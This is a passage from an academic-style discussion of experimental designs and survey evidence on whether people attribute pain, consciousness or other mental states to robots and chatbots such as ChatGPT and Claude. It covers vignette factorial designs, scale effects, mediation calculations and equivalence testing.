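Dafoe and colleagues tested the condition by giving 3,080 Americans a story about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked about ten other features of the country, such as its main religion and oil reserves ten years earlier. These questions were placebo tests, which researchers use to look for an effect where there should be none. In the simplest version of the story, the two groups' answers differed significantly on all ten. People who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to imagine it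 as richer, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Asking readers to consider the situation in the abstract made little difference.

Describing one capacity of an AI similarly changes how people rate another, evidently because they infer one from the other. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Janet Pauketat and colleagues described Corion, a hypothetical AI assistant, as either able or unable to act independently. The independent version raised ratings of Corion's capacity to sense and feel by about 30 points out of 100 (d = 1.30). In a second experiment, describing Corion's senses and emotions raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points (d = 1.64).

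### The two-by-two design

An experimenter can study sophistication and functional role together by writing four versions of a story about a robot. The sophistication cue, *S*, presents the robot as advanced instead of simple. The functional information, *F*, describes a state that does much of what pain does. Each *m* in the table is the average rating of whether the robot feels pain.

| | Functions unstated | Functions stated |
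|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | *m*₀₀ | *m*₀₁ |
| Advanced robot | *m*₁₀ | *m*₁₁ |

Three comparisons summarise the results:

> main effect of *S* = ½[(*m*₁₀ − *m*₀₀) + (*m*₁₁ − *m*₀₁)]
>
> main effect of *F* = ½[(*m*₀₁ − *m*₀₀) + (*m*₁₁ − *m*₁₀)]
>
> interaction = (*m*₁₁ − *m*₀₁) − (*m*₁₀ − *m*₀₀)

A main effect is the difference one cue makes, averaged over both versions of the other cue. Each cue can change both beliefs, so a main effect of *S* would not refute attribution functionalism, and a main effect of *F* would not establish it.

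The interaction measures how much the effect of *S* changes when the story states the functions. It should be negative if sophistication matters only because readers infer the functions from it, and it could be positive if readers find the functions more believable in an advanced robot.

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose a similar strategy of giving or withholding information about a possible intermediate step. This lets researchers estimate a controlled direct effect, here the effect of the advanced description when beliefs about function stay fixed. The difference *m*₁₁ − *m*₀₁ measures this effect only if readers of both stories form the same beliefs about function.

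### Interactions that come from the scale

A rating scale can produce an interaction even when the two cues have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that *S* always strengthens people's underlying impression that a robot feels pain by 1 point, and *F* always strengthens it by 2.5. The scale stops at 7, so participants have to record any stronger impression as 7. In this invented example, everyone who reads the same version has the same impression:

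| Version | Underlying impression | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, functions unstated | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Advanced, functions unstated | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Simple, functions stated | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Advanced, functions stated | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Sophistication mattered equally whether or not people knew the functions. But the recorded ratings have an interaction of −1, so someone who looked only at these ratings would conclude that sophistication stops mattering once people know the functions.

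Ratings of a robot's pain are more likely to be near the bottom of the scale, where the error is in the opposite direction. If the lowest possible rating were 1, underlying impressions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would be recorded as 1, 1, 2 and 3. Sophistication would then seem to matter only when the functions were stated, which could be mistaken for evidence that a better builder made those functions believable. In real experiments, only some participants reach the end of the scale, so the averages are distorted less, but in the same direction.

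The problem can also arise away from the ends of the rating scale. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Equal increases in speed save unequal amounts of time, though both are valid measures. Likewise, equal differences in ratings may not reflect equal differences in the impressions behind them. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that a change of scale can remove any interaction unless the lines on a graph cross. They would cross if, for example, the advanced description raised ratings when the functions were unstated but lowered them when they were stated. None of the main views predicts that. *Buy three but get only two* argues that the smallest of the two main effects and the interaction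 is always uninterpretable, so a small average effect of *S* could also be a product of the scale.

Statistical models can help. A two-sided Tobit model treats the lowest and highest ratings as limits that may conceal more extreme impressions:

> *Y*\* = *a* + *bS* + *cF* + *dSF* + error
>
> *Y* = min{max(*Y*\*, 1), 7}

Here *Y*\* is the underlying impression, *Y* is the recorded rating and *d* is the interaction. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used this kind of model to check whether a ceiling had hidden a treatment's effect on attitudes, and found no evidence that it had. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, recommend ordered-probit models, which don't assume that the steps between ratings are equal. Domingue (2022) found that ordinary linear models give badly biased estimates of interactions for two-valued answers, so switching to yes-or-no questions doesn't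 solve the problem. No model can recover much information if nearly everyone chooses 1, so researchers should first find a question that produces answers around the middle of the scale.

### Dividing an effect between two beliefs

If participants also rate how advanced a robot seems and how fully one of its states does what pain does, researchers can estimate how much each belief contributed to the answers about pain. The numbers in this example are invented:

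| Change to the story | Perceived sophistication | Perceived role | Attribution of pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*: advanced instead of simple | +2 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| *F*: pain-like functions added | +1 | +2 | +1.7 |

Let *s* be the rise in attribution for each extra point of perceived sophistication when perceived role stays fixed. Let *r* be the rise for each extra point of perceived role when perceived sophistication stays fixed. The rows of the table then give two equations:

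> 2*s* + 0.5*r* = 0.6
>
> *s* + 2*r* = 1.7

From the second equation, *s* = 1.7 − 2*r*. Substituting this into the first gives 3.4 − 3.5*r* = 0.6, so *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.1.

The advanced description therefore raised attribution by 0.2 points through perceived sophistication (2 × 0.1) and by 0.4 through inferred role (0.5 × 0.8). Two thirds of the apparent effect of sophistication came from functions that readers inferred but the story never mentioned. The functional description raised attribution by 1.7 points, 1.6 of them through perceived role.

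This calculation is possible because the two cues changed the beliefs in different proportions. Suppose instead that *S* raised perceived sophistication by 2 and perceived role by 1, *F* raised them by 1 and 0.5, and attribution rose by 0.6 with *S* and 0.3 with *F*. The equations would be 2*s* + *r* = 0.6 and *s* + 0.5*r* = 0.3, which are equivalent. The results would fit equally well whether sophistication accounted for all of the rise in attribution (*s* = 0.3, *r* = 0) or none of it (*s* = 0, *r* = 0.6), and testing more people wouldn't show which was right.

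Cues that raise the two beliefs in nearly the same proportion are almost as unhelpful. If *S* raised the beliefs by 2 and 1.8, and *F* raised both by 1, an error of 0.1 in the measured effect of *F* on attribution would change the estimate of *r* by 1. The same error in the original example would change it by less than 0.06.

### What the calculation assumes

In these linear equations, an extra point of perceived role adds 0.8 whether a reader's rating starts at 1 or 5, and however advanced the robot seems. This would be wrong if people took the idea of a robot's pain seriously only after reaching some threshold.

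The cues also must not affect the answers in any other way, an assumption statisticians call an exclusion restriction. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of how employers plan for AI, makes the same assumption about a single belief and describes it as unlikely to fail during a short survey. The assumption is riskier for stories about robots, because participants may repeat mental words from the description or find an advanced robot more likeable. Random errors in the belief ratings should average out in large groups, but if a question about function partly measures admiration, the analysis would attribute some of sophistication's effect to role.

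Finally, the calculation treats everyone alike. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) explains that standard estimates can miss the average effect of a belief if the people whose beliefs change most also respond unusually to those beliefs. For example, engineers might infer that a robot has many functions because its builder is famous, but refuse to attribute pain to any robot. The average rise in perceived role would then exaggerate how much inferred functions affected the answers.

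People do seem to differ in how they make these judgements. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* reports a separate regression for each of 123 respondents, and 82 of these regressions were significant overall. Emotional expression was a significant positive predictor in only 35 of the 82, and self-reflection in 39. Some effects probably went undetected because there was limited data from each person, but the results are a reason to check whether an average hides differences between people.

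The results for Corion are suitable for a rough trial of the method. The text about autonomy raised perceived autonomy by 63 points, perceived sentience by 30 and general ratings of Corion's mind by 28.5. The text about sentience raised them by 37, 63 and 44.7. If *a* and *n* are the contributions of each point of perceived autonomy and perceived sentience, then:

> 63*a* + 30*n* = 28.5
>
> 37*a* + 63*n* = 44.7

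The solution is roughly *a* = 0.16 and *n* = 0.62. On these figures, almost two thirds of the autonomy text's effect on the mind ratings came from readers assuming that Corion could sense and feel. That share may be too high, because the mind ratings included questions about feelings and so overlapped with the sentience ratings. The two texts also came from separate experiments.

Pauketat and colleagues then ran two experiments in which every participant read both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. The effect of autonomy on the mind ratings fell from 1.47 standard deviations to about 0.8 in one experiment and 0.7 in the other. This fits the conclusion that much of the original effect depended on participants assuming Corion was sentient, although some of it clearly did not.

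### Keeping the beliefs apart

Studies need a manipulation check for each belief, but asking about function before pain may make people think about function when they answer the pain question. If the function question comes second, people may adjust their answer to fit what they said about pain. Researchers can randomise the order to see whether it matters, as Dafoe and colleagues did. They can also give the belief questions to a separate group, but then they can't compare a person's beliefs with that person's attributions.

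Describing the functions in every version leaves readers less to guess. When Pauketat and colleagues described both of Corion's capacities, the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience fell from 1.30 standard deviations to about 0.25, and the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell from 1.64 to about 0.43. Dafoe and colleagues found something similar when they specified the country's trade, alliances and military strength. Differences in beliefs about trade and alliances shrank but did not disappear, and large differences remained in beliefs about unspecified features, such as religion.

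Telling readers that a simple robot and an advanced one share a function can even increase the difference in what they believe about the robots' other functions. If both robots avoid whatever damages them, readers may imagine a bumper switch in the simple one and something more like pain in the advanced one. A long list of functions is also hard to believe when the robot is supposed to be simple.

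Readers also may not agree that the functions amount to the mental state. In one of Sytsma and Machery's studies, 25 people read a story in which a stockbroker described depression as a decrease in activity that gives time to reflect on mistakes. In the story, Acme Corporation was in exactly this state, yet participants gave "Acme Corporation is depressed" an average of only 4.1 on a seven-point scale from weird to natural. Sytsma and Machery suspected that participants had treated the stockbroker's account as a technical redefinition of the word.

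Experimenters could instead tell participants that the robot has no capacities beyond those in the story. This blocks more inferences than a list does, but the denial is a strong cue, as it may have been for Kneer and Stuart's unsophisticated Jarvis. Some denials, such as the statement that Corion has no emotions, also give participants the answer to the question they are being asked.

Dafoe and colleagues had more success with a story in which chance decided the feature of interest. An assassin shot the president of a fragile democracy, which stayed democratic if the president survived and became a dictatorship if the president died. Since a bullet's path doesn't depend on a country's religion or oil, readers had little reason to change their beliefs about those features. Differences on most of the placebo questions were much smaller than in the other versions. A story about robots could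 similarly use a lottery to decide which robots receive a particular component.

However, researchers have to describe lotteries carefully. In another of Dafoe and colleagues' experiments, an employer allocated free childcare places by lottery, and people's beliefs about the company still depended on whether they had won. The story didn't give the odds, so winners may have assumed that the company was generous and losers that it offered only a few places. Even a clearly described lottery won't prevent conversational inference, because readers may still wonder why the story mentions a component at all.

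Writing many vignettes for each condition makes a result less likely to depend on the details of one story. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), a study of AI at work, combined four kinds of task with three two-level features to make 32 vignettes about AI, and each participant judged eight. Researchers could use the same method to vary a robot's builder, task and surroundings. But people who read several versions may notice what changes and guess the hypothesis. Averaging across stories also won't remove a bias they all share, such as readers expecting any robot from a leading laboratory to monitor damage.

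Conjoint designs like Ladak and colleagues' still let participants guess at features missing from the table. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) raises another concern, about attention and salience. Putting "complexity" in its own row may make people consider it more carefully than they would in an ordinary description.

### Showing that a cue makes no difference

To support attribution functionalism, researchers would have to show that sophistication makes no difference once beliefs about function are the same. A non-significant result isn't enough, so they need an equivalence test to check whether the effect is too small to matter. They choose a margin, such as 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, then test whether the true difference is above −0.3 and whether it is below +0.3. They can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

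Such tests require large samples. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, as the ratings of Jimmy nearly did, the number of people needed for each version is approximately:

> *n* = 2 × 2² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.3² ≈ 760

This gives an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when there is truly no difference, with each test at the 5% level.

An equivalence test can also miss a real difference. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* reports simulations in which estimates of real differences shrank towards zero as more answers reached the end of the scale, until the test supported equivalence. If nearly everyone is certain that no robot feels pain, the test could therefore support equivalence for almost any cue, whether or not the cue matters.

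### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would combine several of these remedies. All participants would read about a warehouse robot with wheels, a camera and two metal arms, so its body and purpose would stay constant. Half would read that it is one of the simplest robots on the market, built by a small firm. The others would read that it is one of the most advanced, built by a leading laboratory. The story would also vary what readers learn about a plug-in module:

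- **No module mentioned.** Readers have to guess how the robot responds to damage.
- **Damage module.** When a part breaks, the module enters a state that interrupts the robot's work, overrides its other goals and makes it shield the broken part. The state lasts until someone repairs the part. Afterwards the robot avoids whatever caused the damage, even if this slows its work.
- **Stock module.** An equally complicated module keeps track of missing goods. A broken part simply stops working, and the robot carries on with the rest.

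In the last two versions, an outside company makes both modules and has confirmed that they work identically in simple and advanced robots. The company randomly assigns each module to half of the robots of each kind. Readers then can't infer from a robot's module how advanced the robot is, and they have no reason to trust the module more or less because of the robot builder's reputation. The descriptions should avoid mental words such as "notices" and "remembers".

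Each participant would read one of several warehouse stories, all ending with a falling box crushing one of the robot's arms. Participants would rate whether the robot feels pain, whether it sees the colour of the box and whether it knows where the box belongs. They would also say whether they meant each answer literally, and rate how advanced the robot seems and what happens inside it after the damage. Researchers would use a pilot study to adjust the pain question until answers no longer clustered at the bottom of the scale. With 760 people for each of the six combinations, the experiment would need about 4,600 participants.

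The main views predict different patterns for pain:

| View | Advanced v. simple, no module mentioned | Advanced v. simple, same module | Damage v. stock module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution functionalism | Higher if readers infer functions | No difference | Higher |
| Sophistication alone matters | Higher | Higher | No difference |
| Both matter separately | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Embodiment view | No difference | No difference | No difference |

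The most important comparison is between advanced and simple robots with the same module. If their ratings were equivalent, while the damage module clearly raised attributions of pain, attribution functionalism would have passed a demanding test. If the advanced robot scored higher, readers' answers about what happens inside it would show whether they had assumed further functions, and the two-equation method would estimate how much of the difference those assumptions explain.

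Answers about seeing and knowing would provide a second test. If people judge by functional role, the damage module should raise ratings of pain much more than ratings of seeing, since the robot's camera works the same way in every story. The module should raise both ratings if people rely instead on a general impression of sophistication.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes a related test for AI systems. Researchers would vary the outward signs of consciousness separately from a system's underlying causal properties. This could show whether people respond to appearances, but a sign such as fluent talk about feelings can suggest both that a machine is advanced and that it has a particular inner state. The module experiment varies those two suggestions separately.

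If pain ratings stayed near the bottom in all six combinations despite the pilot study, either the embodiment view or a floor effect could explain the result. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with a robot whose arms and control system are grown from living tissue, keeping the modules and the robot's behaviour the same. The embodiment view predicts that pain ratings would rise whichever module the robot has. Attribution functionalism predicts a rise only if the living parts lead readers to believe something new about what happens inside the robot when the box falls.

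## Judgements about chatbots and language models

Participants who judge the robot Jimmy know only what they have read in a short story, whereas most people have already heard of ChatGPT and many have talked to it. Although researchers can't control these existing beliefs, they can test whether people judge familiar systems in the same way as invented robots.

In mid-2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two thirds attributed at least some consciousness to it. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, people who used such tools more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to ChatGPT.

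### High ratings for intelligence, low ratings for experience

Colombatto and Fleming's figure of two thirds counts everyone who chose 2 or higher on a 100-point scale as attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT. A rating of 1 meant that ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences". *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) used the same scale with 410 American adults in July and August 2024. Of these, 57% chose 2 or higher, but the median rating was only 6. The mean was 21.5 because a minority gave much higher ratings.

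*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults, which asked about AI systems in general rather than ChatGPT. Some respondents estimated the chance that such systems already had subjective experience, and their median answer was 5%. Both results suggest that most Americans thought conscious AI unlikely without quite ruling it out, although a rating of 6 out of 100 is not the same as a 6% chance.

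People rated ChatGPT much higher on intelligence than on experience. Colombatto and colleagues also had participants rate it from 1 to 100 on 20 mental states. The ten related to intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and knowing, averaged 59.4. The ten related to experience, such as fear, pleasure and guilt, averaged 12.3. Wang and Krumhuber's participants had judged robots similarly, rating them fairly high on thinking and low on emotion.

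People's ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence were only weakly linked to their ratings of its consciousness, which is evidence against the idea that people attribute consciousness to whatever seems most advanced. Among people who thought ChatGPT had almost no capacity for experience, those who rated its intelligence 10 points higher rated its consciousness only about 1.6 points higher. Ratings of its capacity for experience predicted ratings of consciousness far better, but this is less informative, because someone who thinks ChatGPT can feel pleasure has already decided that it is conscious.

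The same participants also guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing a choice they thought was ChatGPT's but that actually came from earlier participants' answers. People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence more highly followed the advice more often, while those who rated its experience more highly followed it slightly less often. The intelligence ratings therefore seem to reflect how capable people really thought ChatGPT was, which makes their weak link with consciousness more informative.

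All participants read that OpenAI developed ChatGPT, that it was known for "detailed and articulate responses" and that it had become the fastest-growing consumer application in history. This introduction may have made ChatGPT sound more advanced, but since everyone read it, we can't tell whether it affected the ratings. An experimenter could measure the effect of the praise by leaving it out for half the participants.

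### Facts, emotions and self-reflection

In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Bongsu Kang and colleagues looked for the features of a model's writing that make it seem conscious. They used 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, and 123 South Korean adults rated how conscious the AI seemed in each one. Kang and colleagues don't say when they ran the survey, but it must have been between March 2024, when Anthropic released the model, and February 2025, when the paper was published.

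For each respondent, they fitted a regression of the form:

> *C* = *a* + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*E* + *b*₃*K* + … + error

Here *C* is the respondent's rating of a passage, and *R*, *E* and *K* are the passage's scores for self-reflection, emotionality and knowledge. The dots stand for the other five features. If *b*₃ is negative, the respondent tended to see less consciousness in passages that displayed more knowledge, when the other features were the same.

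Knowledge was the main feature that lowered perceived consciousness, and it was a significant predictor for 39 people, the same number as self-reflection. Extensive knowledge is an obvious sign of an advanced system, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that anything impressive makes a model seem conscious. Fluent language is another such sign, but some people found fluent passages more suggestive of consciousness and others less so. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) also notes this variation, which an average across respondents would hide.

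Kang and colleagues distinguished empathy (understanding other people's feelings) from emotionality (expressing one's own). Emotionality raised perceived consciousness, while empathy made little difference. These readers seem to have accepted that a robot can recognise sadness without being sad. This is a reason to doubt that companion robots seem more emotional only because people expect them to understand their owners' feelings.

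The contrast between knowledge and emotion suggests that people look for particular signs of consciousness, but it doesn't show that they judge by functional role. A passage in which Claude describes its feelings may persuade readers in the same way as a person who says "I'm in pain". Such a statement reports a state but gives little information about what the state does. Self-reflection is a somewhat better clue to function, because a system that reports on its own states may be monitoring them, but it can also make a model sound more advanced. Kang and colleagues' participants did not rate how sophisticated each passage seemed, so the study is stronger evidence against a simple preference for knowledgeable machines than against any effect of perceived sophistication.

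The features also occurred together in ways that the researchers did not control. Claude probably said more about itself in conversations about its own nature than in conversations about history or chemistry. Kang and colleagues checked for overlap with the variance inflation factor:

> VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²)

In this formula, *R*² is the proportion of the variation in one feature that the other seven can predict. Kang and colleagues report that every VIF was below 10, so *R*² could have been almost 0.9, though the actual overlap may have been much smaller. If most emotional passages were also self-reflective, it would have been hard to tell from the regressions which feature mattered.

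They also sorted respondents into seven groups by the features that influenced them. One group responded mainly to emotion, another to self-reflection and another to unexpected ideas, much as some people attribute more mind to unpredictable gadgets. These groups are tentative because there were only 82 respondents and nobody has checked whether the same groups would appear in a new sample.

An experiment could separate the features by editing a single reply. Suppose Claude has answered a question about volcanoes. One version could add more facts, another could add a sentence of the same length about how uneasy the question makes Claude feel, and a third could show Claude noticing and correcting a contradiction in its answer. If readers care about what a state does, the correction should make them more likely to think that Claude knows when it is wrong, even though it contains no emotional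 language. Telling half of the readers that the reply came from an older model would show whether the model's reputation also matters.

### Tools, companions and therapists

A chatbot's purpose can influence people in the same way as a robot's. In a November 2024 video experiment by Chen and colleagues, presenting language models as companions raised ratings of their mental capacities. Presenting them as tools did not, but viewers of the tool video were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted than people who had watched no video (5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.70). They also trusted models' output more than viewers of the companion video did (4.77, compared with 4.31).

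People can evidently come to see a model as more useful without thinking it has more of a mind. They may also have already regarded language models as tools, in which case the tool video had little to change. The companion video contradicted that view, so it could affect their answers more.

Chen and colleagues consider two ways the companion video could have worked. It may have made language models seem more human in general, so that people attributed all kinds of human capacities to them. Its viewers did rate the models as more humanlike (2.62, compared with 2.15 for everyone else). Alternatively, the video may have changed people's beliefs about particular capacities. The second explanation seems to fit better, since ratings of physiological capacities such as tiredness did not rise. But those ratings averaged about 1.1 on a scale that starts at 1, so a floor effect may have hidden a small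 rise.

In the follow-up study by Chen and colleagues in August 2025, participants also used a fictitious model called Theta to answer eight factual questions. Theta's replies came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and half of them contradicted themselves. Some participants rated the mental capacities of language models before using Theta and others afterwards. Using Theta first lowered the average rating for cognitive capacities from 5.33 to 4.79 among those who had seen the tool video, and from 5.83 to 5.41 among those who had seen the companion video. It had no detectable effect on ratings of the other capacities.

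Poor answers presumably made language models seem less sophisticated, and only judgements about thinking fell. Wang and Krumhuber found the same pattern when they described robots as having little economic value. The evidence from Theta is fairly weak, though, because the difference was not significant across all four groups together and appeared only when the researchers analysed each group separately.

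In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most members of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to perform as well as a human therapist, judge or author of complex books. Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 582 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and there was no task on the list that a majority of them thought required subjective experience.

If people think a therapist needs feelings, learning that a chatbot is a good therapist should give them a reason to attribute feelings to it. But they could equally well conclude that a therapist doesn't need feelings. The AI researchers may have reached their view this way, after watching machines master one task after another that had once seemed to require a mind. Learning what a model can do may therefore make people more likely to attribute feelings to it at first, but have less effect as they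 get used to the idea that a machine can do these things without feelings.

When people explain why an AI seemed conscious, they often mention how it responded to them. *Behaviourism's Revenge* (Shevlin, 2025) describes a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project of tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries. Over a third said they had felt that an AI system truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. They were less impressed by stock expressions of empathy than by behaviour that adapted to the conversation, such as a model "slowly changing its tone" or asking an unprompted question.

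This fits Kang and colleagues' finding about empathy, and it is better evidence that people respond to functional role. A gradual change of tone, unlike a stock phrase, suggests that something in the system keeps track of the conversation and affects what it writes next. But adaptive behaviour also seems more sophisticated than stock phrases, and people don't always know what influenced them. The figure of over a third also combines two different impressions, since someone can feel understood by a chatbot without thinking that it is conscious. The figure concerns AI systems in general, so we can't link it to any particular model.

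### Do people who know chatbots better see more mind in them?

The South Koreans who read passages by Claude 3 Opus also rated how likely the model was to be conscious. As Colombatto and Fleming found with ChatGPT, those who used chatbots more often gave higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.31). So did those who knew more about language models (0.34). Only 9% of all respondents chose the lowest of the five ratings, and 46% chose one of the top two. They were much more open to the idea that a model could be conscious than the Americans who judged ChatGPT, perhaps partly because they had just read 99 passages, some of them full of emotion and self-reflection.

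Using a chatbot could make people attribute more mental capacities to it by showing them what it can do. Colombatto and colleagues cite a study in which reading as few as three answers from language models raised such attributions. But the results for Theta suggest that the quality of the answers matters. Attributing a mind to a chatbot could also increase its use, since people who suspect that it has one may find it more interesting to talk to.

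A comparison of two large samples shows how misleading the link with familiarity can be. In November and December 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the same survey to 1,099 American adults whom the polling company Ipsos had recruited to match the national population and to 1,510 from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026).

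| | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Had had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Believed that sentient robots or AIs exist | 17% | 11% |
| Did not believe this | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Average score for perceived mind in AI | 45.6 | 40.6 |

The Prolific sample knew AI better than the Ipsos sample but saw less mind in it, scoring 5 points lower. Across people, though, those who read and watched more about AI tended to see more mind in it, and this tendency alone would have put the Prolific sample about 1.4 points higher. Demographic differences did not explain the gap either. People who join research websites must differ from the rest of the population in some other way that affects their answers.

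Chen and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, as did Colombatto and colleagues, so their averages may underestimate how much mind Americans as a whole see in language models. Comparisons between groups within each study are safer, because every group came from the same source.

### Have attributions risen as models improved?

Language models have become far more capable since 2023. If perceived sophistication makes people attribute mental states to a machine, and if people have noticed the improvement, attributions should have risen. Three pairs of surveys allow a rough test:

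| Survey | What people judged | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto, Fleming and colleagues | ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences" (lowest rating) | 33% (mid-2023) | 43% (July–August 2024) |
| Chen and colleagues | Cognitive capacities of language models, from 1 to 7 | 5.58 (November 2024) | 5.22 (August 2025) |
| Chen and colleagues | "Emotional" capacities of language models, from 1 to 7 | 2.14 (November 2024) | 2.19 (August 2025) |
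| Sentience Institute | Sentient robots or AIs already exist | 19% (2023) | 17% (November–December 2024) |

None of these results shows a clear rise, and two show a fall. The longest series is from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to AI. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) compares the first two waves of the survey, from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The proportion of people who believed that sentient AI existed hardly changed, from 18% in 2021 to 19% in 2023. It was 17% in late 2024, with a margin of error of about two points either way, so belief in sentient AI may not have changed.

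People rated the capacities of existing AIs slightly higher in 2023 than in 2021. According to the Sentience Institute, they saw more mind in these AIs, including a greater capacity to think analytically, and this was among the nine statistically significant changes in 93 comparisons. ChatGPT may have led people to believe that AI could think better than they had supposed, without leading more of them to believe that any AI was sentient.

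Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall in attributions of consciousness to ChatGPT (*p* is about 0.01 on a simple comparison of the two percentages). But the second survey included the advice task, and Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 people who had failed to pay attention to the advice. Someone who picks a number from 1 to 100 without thinking will rarely pick 1, so removing inattentive people increases the proportion who gave the lowest rating. In the extreme case where none of those 82 people had chosen 1, keeping them would have reduced the figure from 43% to 36%, close to the original 33%. The advice task itself is a less likely explanation, because people who did it before rating ChatGPT's consciousness gave slightly higher ratings than those who did it afterwards.

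Chen and colleagues' surveys also differed from each other. People rated 40 capacities, including feeling tired, in November 2024, but only ten in August 2025. Reasoning may seem more plausible for a language model when listed with tiredness, which could have raised the cognitive ratings in the earlier survey. The researchers also switched from screening participants on their knowledge of AI to asking about their use of language models.

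The capacities labelled "emotional" in this comparison were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness. None of them is an emotion, so the steady average doesn't tell us whether people became more or less willing to attribute feelings to language models. Participants gave high ratings to a group of capacities that included knowing and reasoning, and very low ratings to a group that included beliefs and thoughts. This is odd, because philosophers usually hold that anyone who knows something also believes it. Participants who gave the high ratings may have meant only that language models store and process information.

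Even identical surveys would be hard to interpret, because people's experience of AI has changed. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 33% of American adults had heard or read "a lot" about AI in the summer of 2023, compared with 47% in June 2025 and 48% in February 2026, when the question no longer included a definition of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023. Some of what people heard was probably about machines that seem conscious, and some about machines that make things up. Either kind of publicity could change attributions of mind without any change in the models.

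The meaning of the question can change too. In February 2026, 29% of Pew's respondents said chatbots were the first kind of AI that came to mind, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Someone who answered a question about "robots/AIs" in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, must have been thinking of something else. Attributions to chatbots could therefore have risen while the percentage stayed steady, if people used to answer with more impressive fictional robots in mind.

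A more basic problem is that perceived sophistication may not have risen with actual capability. Chen and colleagues' cognitive ratings, the closest measure of it in these surveys, fell. People astonished by their first conversation with ChatGPT may have come to take its abilities for granted and notice its mistakes instead. Shevlin gives an example of the opposite mismatch in ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that did little more than turn people's statements into questions, yet convinced many of them that they were talking to a human.

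Developers also change how models talk. In Shevlin's view, language models became popular products mainly through changes in interface and manner, including politeness, turn-taking and a consistent persona, rather than through a fundamental advance in what they could do. If self-reflection and emotion make a model seem conscious, a new model could be much more capable and yet seem less conscious because its developer trained it to say less about its own feelings.

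A clear rise would not have settled the question in favour of sophistication either. Many newer chatbots store information about their users between conversations and adapt to them over time, so people have learned about new functions as well as general improvements. To separate these changes from publicity and habit, researchers could have people talk to an old model and a new one in the same week, both with the same persona. They could then add memory of earlier conversations to the old model, or remove it from the new one, and see whether memory or the general improvements made more difference to what people attributed to the models.
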